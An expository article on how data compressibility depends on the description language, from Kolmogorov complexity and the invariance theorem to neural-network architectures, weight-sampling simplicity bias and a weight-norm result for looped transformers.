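# Architecture dependence of what counts as compressible for a neural network

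## What does it mean for a neural network to compress data?

Compressing data means describing them in fewer symbols than a verbatim copy, while still allowing the original to be recovered exactly. This works only for data that contain some regularity, and only in a language that can state that regularity briefly. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the network predicts its data well. Data to which the network assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction gives a shorter description, and every trained predictor is also a compressor. The network's architecture, meaning its fixed wiring, serves as part of the language. It affects which regularities have short descriptions, so one network may be able to compress data that another cannot.

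### Prediction and code length

A bit is one binary digit, and n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities, so naming one of eight equally likely outcomes takes 3 bits, which is −log2(1/8). When some outcomes are more likely than others, a good code uses fewer bits for the common ones. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives an example with the codewords a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split 01011 into a, b, c without separators. The codeword lengths equal −log2 p if a occurs half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, since −log2(1/2) = 1 and −log2(1/4) = 2. Every probability distribution has a code of this kind in which an outcome of probability p takes −log2 p bits, rounded up, and the codeword lengths of any such code also define a distribution.

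Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which limits the number of short codewords. No code can shorten more than a fraction 2^−k of all strings of a given length by more than k bits. For 20 bits, that is less than one string in a million. A short description is evidence of a pattern only if the code was chosen before seeing the data, because someone who already has the string can assign it the codeword 1 whether or not it has a pattern.

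Text, images and sound are long sequences, and a network can predict them one item at a time. Arithmetic coding, described in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), turns these predictions into a code. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the piece for the actual symbol, divides that piece according to the predictions for the next symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities p predicted for the actual symbols. The encoder sends a binary fraction that identifies this interval, which takes about as many bits as the sum of −log2 p over the symbols. The decoder recovers the symbols by running the same predictor and dividing the intervals in the same way. Rounding adds about a bit for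 the whole message, which the figures below ignore.

The sum of −log2 p is also the log loss that language-model training minimizes. Standard training therefore already aims at maximum compression, as Delétang and colleagues point out. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions and very little on the coder.

### One string, three learners

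The string 01010101 takes 8 bits verbatim. Suppose a learner tracks only how often each symbol has occurred and predicts with Laplace's add-one rule, under which the probability of a 1 is (n1 + 1)/(n + 2) after n symbols of which n1 were 1s. It assigns the symbols in the string probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2 and 4/9. Their product is 1/630, so the code length is −log2(1/630), or about 9.3 bits, which is longer than the verbatim copy. Each 1 gets a probability below one half because the preceding symbols always include more 0s than 1s.

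A second learner uses the same add-one rule but keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. It gives the first symbol probability 1/2. The four 1s that follow a 0 get 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which multiply to 1/5, and the three 0s that follow a 1 get 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which multiply to 1/4. The whole string has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/40 and takes 5.3 bits to encode. This learner can therefore compress the eight-symbol string, while the one that counts frequencies cannot.

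More memory does not always improve compression. The table adds two strings and a learner that keeps separate counts for each pair of preceding symbols and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the first two symbols. All code lengths are in bits.

| What the learner counts | 00000000 | 01010101 | 00110011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each symbol | 3.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| each symbol, given the one before | 4.0 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
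| each symbol, given the two before | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Each learner describes exactly one string more briefly than the other learners do. The drawback of the longer memory is that it spreads the counts over more contexts, and the predictions in each new context start again at one half.

Compressors for real data differ in much the same way. Delétang and colleagues compared several on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The general-purpose program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size, while FLAC, an audio format, reduced it only to 89.5%. FLAC did better on the speech, reducing it to 30.9% compared with 36.4% for gzip. A small network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, reduced the text to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Chinchilla 70B, a large language model trained mainly on text, reduced the image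 patches to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. Both networks are transformers, an architecture described below, so architecture alone cannot explain the gap between them, and scale and training data also matter.

### Shortest programs and two-part codes

Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to avoid this relativity by using a language that can state any regularity. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer once it has a translator. Grünwald contrasts three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and it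 can be compressed to roughly 72% of its length.

The definition still depends on a choice of machine. A theorem limits the disagreement between any two universal machines to a constant, though Grünwald notes that this is of little use for small samples. No program can compute the complexity of every string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further limitation that matters more for networks. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string, so a short program (the generator plus the seed) outputs that string. Without the seed, however, no observer whose computing time grows only polynomially can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it. If such generators exist, their outputs are highly compressible in Kolmogorov's sense but look like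 noise to any network of practical size.

Practical work uses weaker languages, in which one can compute the length of a description. The usual form is the two-part code, which encodes a model H and then encodes the data D using H, for a total length of L(H) + L(D|H). The second term is −log2 P(D|H), the code length from above. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can run exactly through n points, so the data take almost no bits to encode once the curve is known, but the polynomial's n coefficients take many. A cubic that misses most of the points slightly can give a shorter total description.

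The same trade-off applies to large networks. In the comparison by Delétang and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 compressed the gigabyte of text to 8.9% of its original size. At 2 bytes per weight, the model takes up 14 gigabytes, so the two-part total is 1,408.9% of the original. A prequential code avoids sending the weights by encoding each item with a model trained on the items before it, as the add-one counters do.

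The two-part code does not specify how to encode the model. The same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, so Grünwald warns that the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. Sterkenburg (2026) makes the more general point in *Solomonoff Induction* that calling something compressible presupposes a particular description-length function, just as calling it probable presupposes a particular probability distribution.

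### What four architectures share and restrict

Many different rules fit any finite set of training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is its systematic preference among those rules. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, stress that this preference is independent of the observed data. The "learner" includes the architecture, input encoding, initialization and training procedure, since each can affect which rule is learned. Every learner needs such a bias. Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that the assumptions that let a method succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

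The architectural part of the bias is the easiest to inspect. A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or the output of the layer below, and computes a new list from it, mostly using weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function.

In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every output through its own weight. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, so a layer with as many outputs has 1,048,576 weights. If training produces a detector for a vertical edge in the top left corner, the layer still has to learn the same detector separately for the bottom right corner. Battaglia and colleagues therefore rate this layer's inductive bias as very weak.

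A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the input and applies the same few weights, the kernel, at every position. A 3-by-3 kernel has 9 weights, while the fully connected layer had over a million. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) writes the one-dimensional case as an ordinary weight matrix in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The small patch restricts the layer to local patterns, and the shared kernel makes it respond to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. Both properties suit photographs, where nearby pixels vary together and the statistics are similar across the picture. Relating two distant pixels takes several layers, because each layer widens the area of the input that an output depends on.

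A recurrent layer processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step it combines the current item with a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers from the previous step, to compute a new hidden state. It uses the same weights at every step. The network can use information from earlier items only if the hidden state has retained it, which favours dependence between neighbouring items over dependence across long gaps.

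An attention layer connects every item in a sequence with every other, and computes the strength of each connection from the items themselves. Three weight matrices turn each item into a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies an item's query with all the keys, converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1, and uses these as weights to average the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√n)V, where n is the number of entries in a key. All the items share the same matrices, a form of weight sharing that *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) discusses alongside convolution. The formula does not depend on the distance between items or their order, so shuffling the items only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers, which stack attention layers with small fully connected ones, therefore need another source of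 information about order, usually position markers in the input. Some variants restrict the connections, and most language models let each item draw only on itself and earlier ones. In *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025) classify attention layers by which reorderings of the inputs reorder the outputs in the same way, and find that different layers assume different relations among their inputs.

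### What a network can express, and what training finds

These differences are limited because the architectures overlap a good deal in what they can compute. They can still differ in how compactly they express a function and in whether training finds it. For example, any convolutional layer is also a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat the same values across positions. A fully connected network can therefore express whatever a convolutional network can, but it uses many more weights to do so. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) adds that training is very unlikely to arrive at such weights unless the wiring enforces them.

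*Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?* (2023) constructs a convolutional network for a class of image-recognition tasks and notes that fully connected layers alone could do the same work with about ten times as many parameters. With a code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight, the fully connected network therefore takes about ten times as many bits to describe. A code that abbreviates repeated weights could close much of that gap, so description length depends on the code as well as the architecture.

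Training can also fail to find a solution that an architecture can express. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule (for instance, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's). The networks could express perfect solutions, but training with the standard penalties on large weights, or with no penalty, failed to reach them. It even drove networks away from a perfect solution when they started with one. With a penalty based on description length, training favored perfect solutions over approximations regardless of the optimization algorithm. The failure therefore seems to have come from the training objective rather than the architecture or the optimization algorithm.

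After 01010101, the learner that counts what follows each symbol has a table in which 1 follows 0 with probability 5/6. The learner that counts only how often each symbol occurs cannot record this fact, however long the string grows. Trained networks represent such facts as features, which are properties of the input that a researcher can isolate in the network's activations, for example as a direction in activation space. These features may be real patterns, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines as regularities that permit a description shorter than a verbatim listing, or they may result from the network's architecture. If compressibility varies with the learner, which of one network's features would another learner also find?

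## How much does the choice of description language matter to Kolmogorov complexity?

The choice of description language hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can determine whether a short string counts as compressible or which of two rival hypotheses counts as simpler. A regularity that shortens a description on one universal machine also shortens it on the others, once a translator is added to the program. The length of that translator limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two machines.

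### Adding a translator

K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x on the machine U. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff called a machine U universal if, for every machine V, there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does what V does given p alone. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes his description of v as the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

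The invariance theorem follows almost at once. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then U outputs x when it reads v followed by p, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|,

where |v| is the length of v. If V is also universal, some string u does the same job in the other direction, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. The longer of the two translators gives the translation constant c, and the two complexities of any string differ by at most c. The proof works because neither u nor v depends on x.

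Kolmogorov's condition was weaker than Solomonoff's. He required only that the machine's complexities be minimal up to a constant, however it achieves this. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both conditions give exactly the same set of complexity functions.

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that because of the theorem, mathematicians usually drop the label U and speak of "the" complexity of a string. This is harmless for many purposes. For example, an infinite sequence counts as random if the complexity of its first N symbols never falls below N minus some constant. The choice of machine affects the size of that constant but not whether one exists. Other properties do depend on the machine. For instance, some universal machines give every string an even complexity, and others give every string an odd one.

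### Fixing the machines or fixing the data

Sterkenburg warns that the meaning of "up to a constant" depends on whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. Suppose we first fix two machines with a translation constant of 1,000 bits. The two complexities of a sequence's first n symbols then differ by at most 1,000/n bits per symbol, which is one bit at a thousand symbols and a thousandth of a bit at a million. As the sequence grows, the choice of machine stops mattering to the complexity per symbol. But if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose two machines that make its complexities differ by any amount.

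Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* gives an extreme example. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses, and let U_nice be some simple universal machine. Almost certainly, U_nice has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. A second machine, U_bad, outputs s when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as a program for U_nice. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added to the front. On U_bad, s has complexity 1, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U_nice.

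This is consistent with the theorem because the two translators have very different lengths. U_bad needs one bit to run U_nice's programs, while U_nice needs about a million bits to run U_bad's, since its translator has to contain s.

A ranking can also change between less contrived machines. Suppose string A has complexity 10 and string B has complexity 9 on one machine, while on another A has 6 and B has 8. A translation constant of 5 allows both changes, since A's complexity differs by 4 and B's by 1, but B is simpler on the first machine and A is simpler on the second. If the constant is c, changing machines can lower one string's complexity by c and raise the other's by c, so the theorem guarantees a ranking only when the two complexities differ by more than 2c.

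### How large the constant is

A common objection to Kolmogorov complexity is that the constant dominates at realistic data sizes. Whether it does depends on what one is describing.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That would leave the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Later work on compact languages gives his estimate some support. John Tromp compressed a universal program to 425 bits using combinatory logic, a notation in which programs consist only of functions applied to functions. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They base this on what they call a rough analogy with 8-bit computers, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into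 several kilobytes.

Exact figures are scarce. In reply to a question from Leuenberger (2024), in *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, Tromp remarked that few people have specified a universal machine in full detail. He compared the constant in one theorem on two machines. The theorem states that the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the complexity of the first, plus that of the second given a shortest program for the first, plus the constant. The constant is 2,872 bits on Gregory Chaitin's version of the programming language LISP and 784 bits on Tromp's binary lambda calculus. These figures give an idea of how many bits a fully specified machine needs for routine bookkeeping, but they are not the constants for translating programs from one machine to another.

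The table compares the smallest and largest interpreter sizes with four things one might want to describe. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

| Object | Length in bits | 425 bits, relative to this | 100,000 bits, relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gigabyte of Wikipedia text after gzip | 2.6 billion | 0.00002% | 0.004% |
| the CIFAR-10 training images, uncompressed | 1.2 billion | 0.00003% | 0.008% |
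| the CIFAR-10 training labels | 166,000 | 0.3% | 60% |
| one category defined on four yes/no features | 16 | 27 times | 6,250 times |

The objection is wrong for the total code length of a large dataset. Even if the shortest program for the text were a hundred times shorter than gzip's output, a translator of 100,000 bits would add only 0.4% to its length.

The case is less clear for the labels. Naming one of ten classes takes log2 10 = 3.32 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits, and only a compact translator is negligible by comparison. The translator's length matters more as prediction improves, because the labels then take fewer bits. Once the images were known, a classifier that gave every correct label a probability of 0.95 would need 0.074 bits per label, or 3,700 bits for all of them, not counting the description of the classifier. That total is below the range for ordinary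 interpreters.

For single concepts, the constant can far exceed the length of the description. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, discuss the 65,536 ways of sorting the 16 combinations of four yes/no features into members and non-members. A logical language with nine operators can express every one of these categories in at most eight symbols. With NAND ("not both") as the only operator, some categories need up to 16 symbols, and with only OR and NOT, up to 35. Any category can also be given as a plain list of members in 16 bits, so a 425-bit translator would be far longer than anything it translated.

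A program for a universal machine can define a missing operator once and reuse it, so translating between machines adds only a constant to the program's length. A formula in these logical languages has to write the operator out every time, so the difference in description length between two such languages can keep growing as features are added and formulas get longer.

### Why a hundred bits can matter

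When Kolmogorov complexity is used for prediction, the additive constant becomes a multiplicative factor in prior probabilities. In Solomonoff induction, the prior probability of a string x is the chance that a universal machine running on random bits produces output beginning with x. A program of k bits occurs with probability 2^−k, so each extra bit halves its weight. A difference of 100 bits between two hypotheses is negligible in the total length of a gigabyte of text, but it changes their relative prior probabilities by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

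Data can overcome such a factor if the hypotheses make different predictions. If one hypothesis predicts each new item 0.01 bits better than its rival, it needs 10,000 items to make up for a handicap of 100 bits, and until then the prior determines which hypothesis is favored.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function f whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits equally well and predicts f(0) = 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit the observations, divided equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

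In ordinary algebra, the cubic is needlessly complicated, and most people would reject it for that reason. But in a language whose basic vocabulary includes the expression x³ − 4x², its description can be as short as a straight line's. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing a small class of functions to avoid overfitting, but this doesn't decide between the two either, because there are 361 straight lines in this setting and exactly 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the cubic above.

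Statistical tests are just as sensitive to the choice of description language. Bauwens and colleagues describe a test of whether a surprising event counts against a hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair. The test multiplies the event's probability under the hypothesis by 2^C, where C is the event's complexity. This corrects for the roughly 2^C other events that are at least as simple and would have looked just as striking. Any given string of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^−1000. If its complexity is 980, the result is 2^−20, or about one in a million, which is strong evidence against a fair coin. On a machine where the same string has complexity 1,000, the result is 1, which is no evidence against a fair coin.

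The mathematician Leonid Levin recognized this problem early and argued that, because complexity so often appears in an exponent, the constant must be no more than tens of bits, and ideally a few, to be acceptable in practice. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of that precision in, for example, a legal standard for statistical proof. They mention large language models as a possible source of the probabilities, since these models draw on much past human experience, but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

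### Attempts to remove the choice

The simplest remedy would be for everyone to adopt the same machine, though this convention would still be arbitrary. Levin, Chaitin and Tromp each proposed a machine. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has since made essential use of Levin's, and only Chaitin has made essential use of his own.

Müller tried to derive a preference for natural machines from the machines themselves. U_bad needs one extra bit to run U_nice's programs, but U_nice needs about a million to run U_bad's. Perhaps an unnatural machine is one that other machines cannot easily emulate. Müller turned this idea into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit, it acts as a new machine that takes the rest of the program as input, and this new machine may also be universal. The walk moves to the machine produced by reading a 0 or a 1, with equal chances if both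 are universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights. A weighted average over all machines would then give every string a probability that depended on no particular machine.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless series of universal machines in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next rises quickly towards 1, so the walk has a positive chance of following the series forever and never returning.

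Müller's second proof explains more. One can relabel any machine's outputs using a fixed computable rule that exchanges strings one for one. If one machine emulates another, its relabelled version emulates the other's relabelled version with the same input. Weights based on emulation must therefore be equal for a machine and all its relabelled copies, and since there are infinitely many copies, each weight is zero. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable weights, but the relabelled version of such a set is equally justified. Müller concludes that any attempt to eliminate the choice of machine will leave at least this ambiguity. His proofs cover only weights based on emulation, so this wider conclusion is an argument, not a theorem. It would not apply to a rule that took into account what the strings stand for.

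Another response is to accept that a language must be chosen and rely on data to make the choice irrelevant. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that one can choose a universal machine to predict any continuation of a short sequence. They argue that the problem disappears as the sequence grows, and that putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence would make it long from the start. *Realism about the external world* (2026) is stricter and counts as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine. That policy is safe, but it gives no definite probability for the next symbol of a finite sequence.

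If the data come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors converge with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a more serious difficulty by arguing that two replies in defense of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that priors based on different machines converge with more data. No program can compute a Solomonoff prior, and to this they usually reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge.

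Solomonoff induction converges on any computable source because its prior gives some weight to every computable distribution. No computable predictor can do this for every computable source. Given any such predictor, one can compute a sequence in which it gives each next symbol a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the sequence. Two people who approximate Solomonoff induction using different universal machines may therefore disagree forever, even on data from a computable source.

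Sterkenburg goes further and argues that, for any computable prediction method, someone could choose a universal machine and limits on computing time under which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. So describing a neural network as such an approximation, without naming the machine, doesn't help predict which patterns the network will pick up.

### A language made of what one already knows

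Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the description language according to the information an observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. The length of the shortest description then depends on what its reader has access to. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, by sending a gzip file to someone who has the program to open it, by giving a download command to someone with an internet connection, or by naming the play to someone who knows it by heart.

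In the formal version, a universal machine U has access to a second input q, which holds everything the observer can consult. If q contains an interpreter for another language, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of including its code. In the paper's numbering scheme, the address of the millionth item takes 39 bits. Even with instructions for fetching the item, that is far less than the interpreter's 10,000 to 100,000 bits. The choice of U then matters little, because a program can use any more suitable machine that q contains.

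Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction that has access to q with any rival predictor. The rival's total code length can be shorter by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and q lacks, plus a constant that depends only on U. This information is measured as the number of bits the rival's code would save in describing the data to someone who already has q.

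This gives a principled reason to dismiss U_bad. If the million coin tosses are not in q, a machine with those tosses built in contains a million bits of information about the data, and nobody could have constructed it without seeing them. Grünwald's requirement that the code be chosen before the data rests on the same idea. But once the observer has downloaded the tosses, a short description of them is legitimate.

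An address still adds to the description length. Thirty-nine bits correspond to a factor of more than 500 billion in prior probability, so which items have short addresses can still decide between close hypotheses. Storing everything doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book there would generally be as long as the book itself.

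The larger limitation is that two observers with different information have different languages. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and replace the search for an absolute simplicity with accessibility from a given vantage point. Complexity then depends on the observer as well as the string, which makes disagreements easier to explain. Their example from machine learning is the transformer, which is easy to access today but was not in 1960. They regard it as an open question how much of its design is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

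### Turning objects into strings

Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings, so any other object must first be encoded as one. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that the invariance theorem therefore only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the encoding. They study quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some" and "most". Different binary encodings of quantifiers can produce different complexity rankings.

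The counting learners from the previous section show how this happens. The concept "odd number" for the numbers 0 to 7 can be written as a string with a 1 for each odd number and a 0 for each even one. For the learner that counts what follows each symbol, the description length of this same concept depends on the order of the numbers. The usual order gives 01010101, which takes 5.3 bits. Listing the even numbers first gives 00001111, which takes 7.3 bits. The order 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7 gives 00110011, which takes 9.5 bits, more than the 8 bits of a verbatim copy.

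For universal machines, the theorem covers any change of encoding that a program can carry out. That program is another translator, and the recoding amounts to the relabelling in Müller's second proof. The program's length matters in the same cases as before. If the 1,024 pixel positions of every CIFAR-10 image are shuffled in the same way, specifying the shuffle takes at most log2(1024!), or about 8,800 bits, once for the whole collection, which is negligible next to 1.2 billion bits of images. For a single quantifier or category, the recoding program can easily be longer than the object. A network may also be unable to undo a recoding that a universal machine can undo with a short program. This applies to pixel order and to the tokenizers that cut text into units for language models.

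Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest measuring how easily networks learn a meaning instead of how briefly a program can state it. In an early experiment, they trained networks to judge whether a quantifier was true of a situation. The networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". In later work with many more quantifiers, the order of difficulty was largely the same for transformers and for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They conjecture that the order of difficulty is the same across sufficiently general learners, just as Kolmogorov complexity is the same across universal machines up to a constant.

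The evidence for this conjecture so far covers only a few meanings and architectures, and the networks still receive each situation in some encoding. The conjecture also has no counterpart to the translator that makes the invariance theorem provable. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik themselves say it is false without restrictions, because learners with different biases produce different orders over wholly unnatural sets of meanings.

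## In what sense is a network architecture a description language?

An architecture turns a setting of its weights into a function, much as a universal machine turns a program into an output. This gives two exact ways to measure the length of a function's description in a given architecture. One is to find the probability p that randomly drawn weights compute the function, which corresponds to a code length of −log2 p. The other is to find the shortest encoding of weights that compute it. The two measures can rank functions differently, and description lengths in different architectures are guaranteed to agree up to a translation constant only for networks that can act as universal machines.

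A single artificial neuron is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

| Function | Settings that compute it | −log2 of their share, in bits | Fewest nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 | 1.17 | 0 |
| always 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 1 |
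| copy x1 | 1 | 4.75 | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 4.75 | 3 |
| x1 XOR x2 (exactly one is 1) | 0 | none | none |

Copying x1 and computing AND are equally rare among random settings, but AND takes three times as many nonzero weights. XOR has no description in this language, although a plain list of its four outputs takes only 4 bits. The gap between "always 0" and "always 1" depends on the neuron outputting 0 when the sum is exactly 0.

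### Drawing the weights at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Together with a probability distribution over weights, such as the one from which training starts, this rule gives every function a probability:

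P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a setting of the weights and p(θ) is its probability density. The bracketed term is 1 if the network with those weights computes f, and 0 otherwise. Solomonoff's prior has the same form, with random program bits in place of random weights.

The resulting code length, −log2 P(f), also limits how many extra bits a learner needs because it doesn't know f in advance. Suppose the learner averages the predictions of all the functions, weighted by P(f). Sterkenburg proves a general bound for weighted mixtures, which implies that the learner's total code length for any sequence of labels exceeds that of a predictor that used f from the start by at most −log2 P(f) bits.

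Valle Pérez and colleagues measured these probabilities for a network with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. In up to ten billion random draws, the function of rank r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). If this pattern holds for all functions, code lengths run from 6.5 bits for the most common to about 134 bits for the rarest, compared with 128 bits for a plain list of outputs. Most of this range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws reveal only the more common functions.

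The common functions were also simple ones, in line with an upper bound from earlier work on random inputs to computable maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but simple functions can still be rare. It shows what form a bias would take but not that a network has one, so the evidence for the bias itself comes from the random draws.

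These probabilities describe untrained networks, so they matter for learning only if training tends to find functions in proportion to their share of the weight settings that fit the data. For the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement, with some scatter, between two variants of gradient training and an approximation to random sampling. They call this evidence promising but not settled.

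### One wiring, several languages

The earlier experiments could not show that the bias towards simple functions made networks generalize, because nobody could change the bias much without changing other things. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, avoided this problem by using tanh as the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies after each weighted sum. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and drawing larger random weights for a tanh network weakens the bias. Larger weights barely change the bias in a network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone.

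Their network had ten layers of 40 units and the same seven yes/no inputs. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, it behaved much like a ReLU network. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that corresponds to about 45 bits, compared with 6.5 bits for the most common function in the earlier fit.

This weaker bias had a large effect because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. When each one's probability falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8 they don't cancel, and complex functions dominate.

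Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 input combinations perfectly and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

The two networks had identical layers and connections, so wiring alone doesn't determine the description language. The scale of the initial weights is also part of it, so the probability P(f) is a property of a learner rather than an architecture.

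Both groups measured a function's simplicity by writing its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and testing how much a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which stores repeated phrases, could shorten it. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, although the measures captured different regularities.

### The cheapest weights

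Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks the weights a little at every step, so it favors networks with a small weight norm. The norm here is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to some power p of at least 1. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks, the smallest norm among networks that compute a function is, in the limit, determined by the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

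The class consists of looped transformers with constant-precision weights. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers over and over. In Musat's version, the sequence it works on gains one position per step, which provides unlimited memory. Constant precision means that every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For these networks,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

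where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the norm and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Every nonzero weight adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so the left side is never smaller than the number of nonzero weights.

The proof translates between networks and programs in both directions. To turn a network into a program, Musat lists its nonzero weights. If there are n of them, at most about n neurons do anything, and one can delete the rest. Each weight's position then takes about log2 n bits, and its value takes few bits because the precision is fixed. A program of constant size can simulate any such network from the list. The whole description is about n log2 n bits long, so a network with a small norm cannot compute a function of high complexity.

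Musat turns a program of n bits into a network by storing the bits in the positions of nonzero weights. A large square matrix that is mostly zeros has so many possible arrangements of its nonzero entries that each nonzero entry carries close to log2 n bits, so about n/log2 n of them are enough. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time using a row counter and a column counter, and the rest of the network runs the recovered program as a universal machine would. For long programs, the parts outside the matrix add a negligible amount.

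The formula holds only in the limit of long programs, and the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular length. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but with the matrix size used in the proof, the matrix alone needs about 375,000. That count comes within a factor of two of the formula only beyond roughly ten trillion bits. Another matrix size would reduce the excess.

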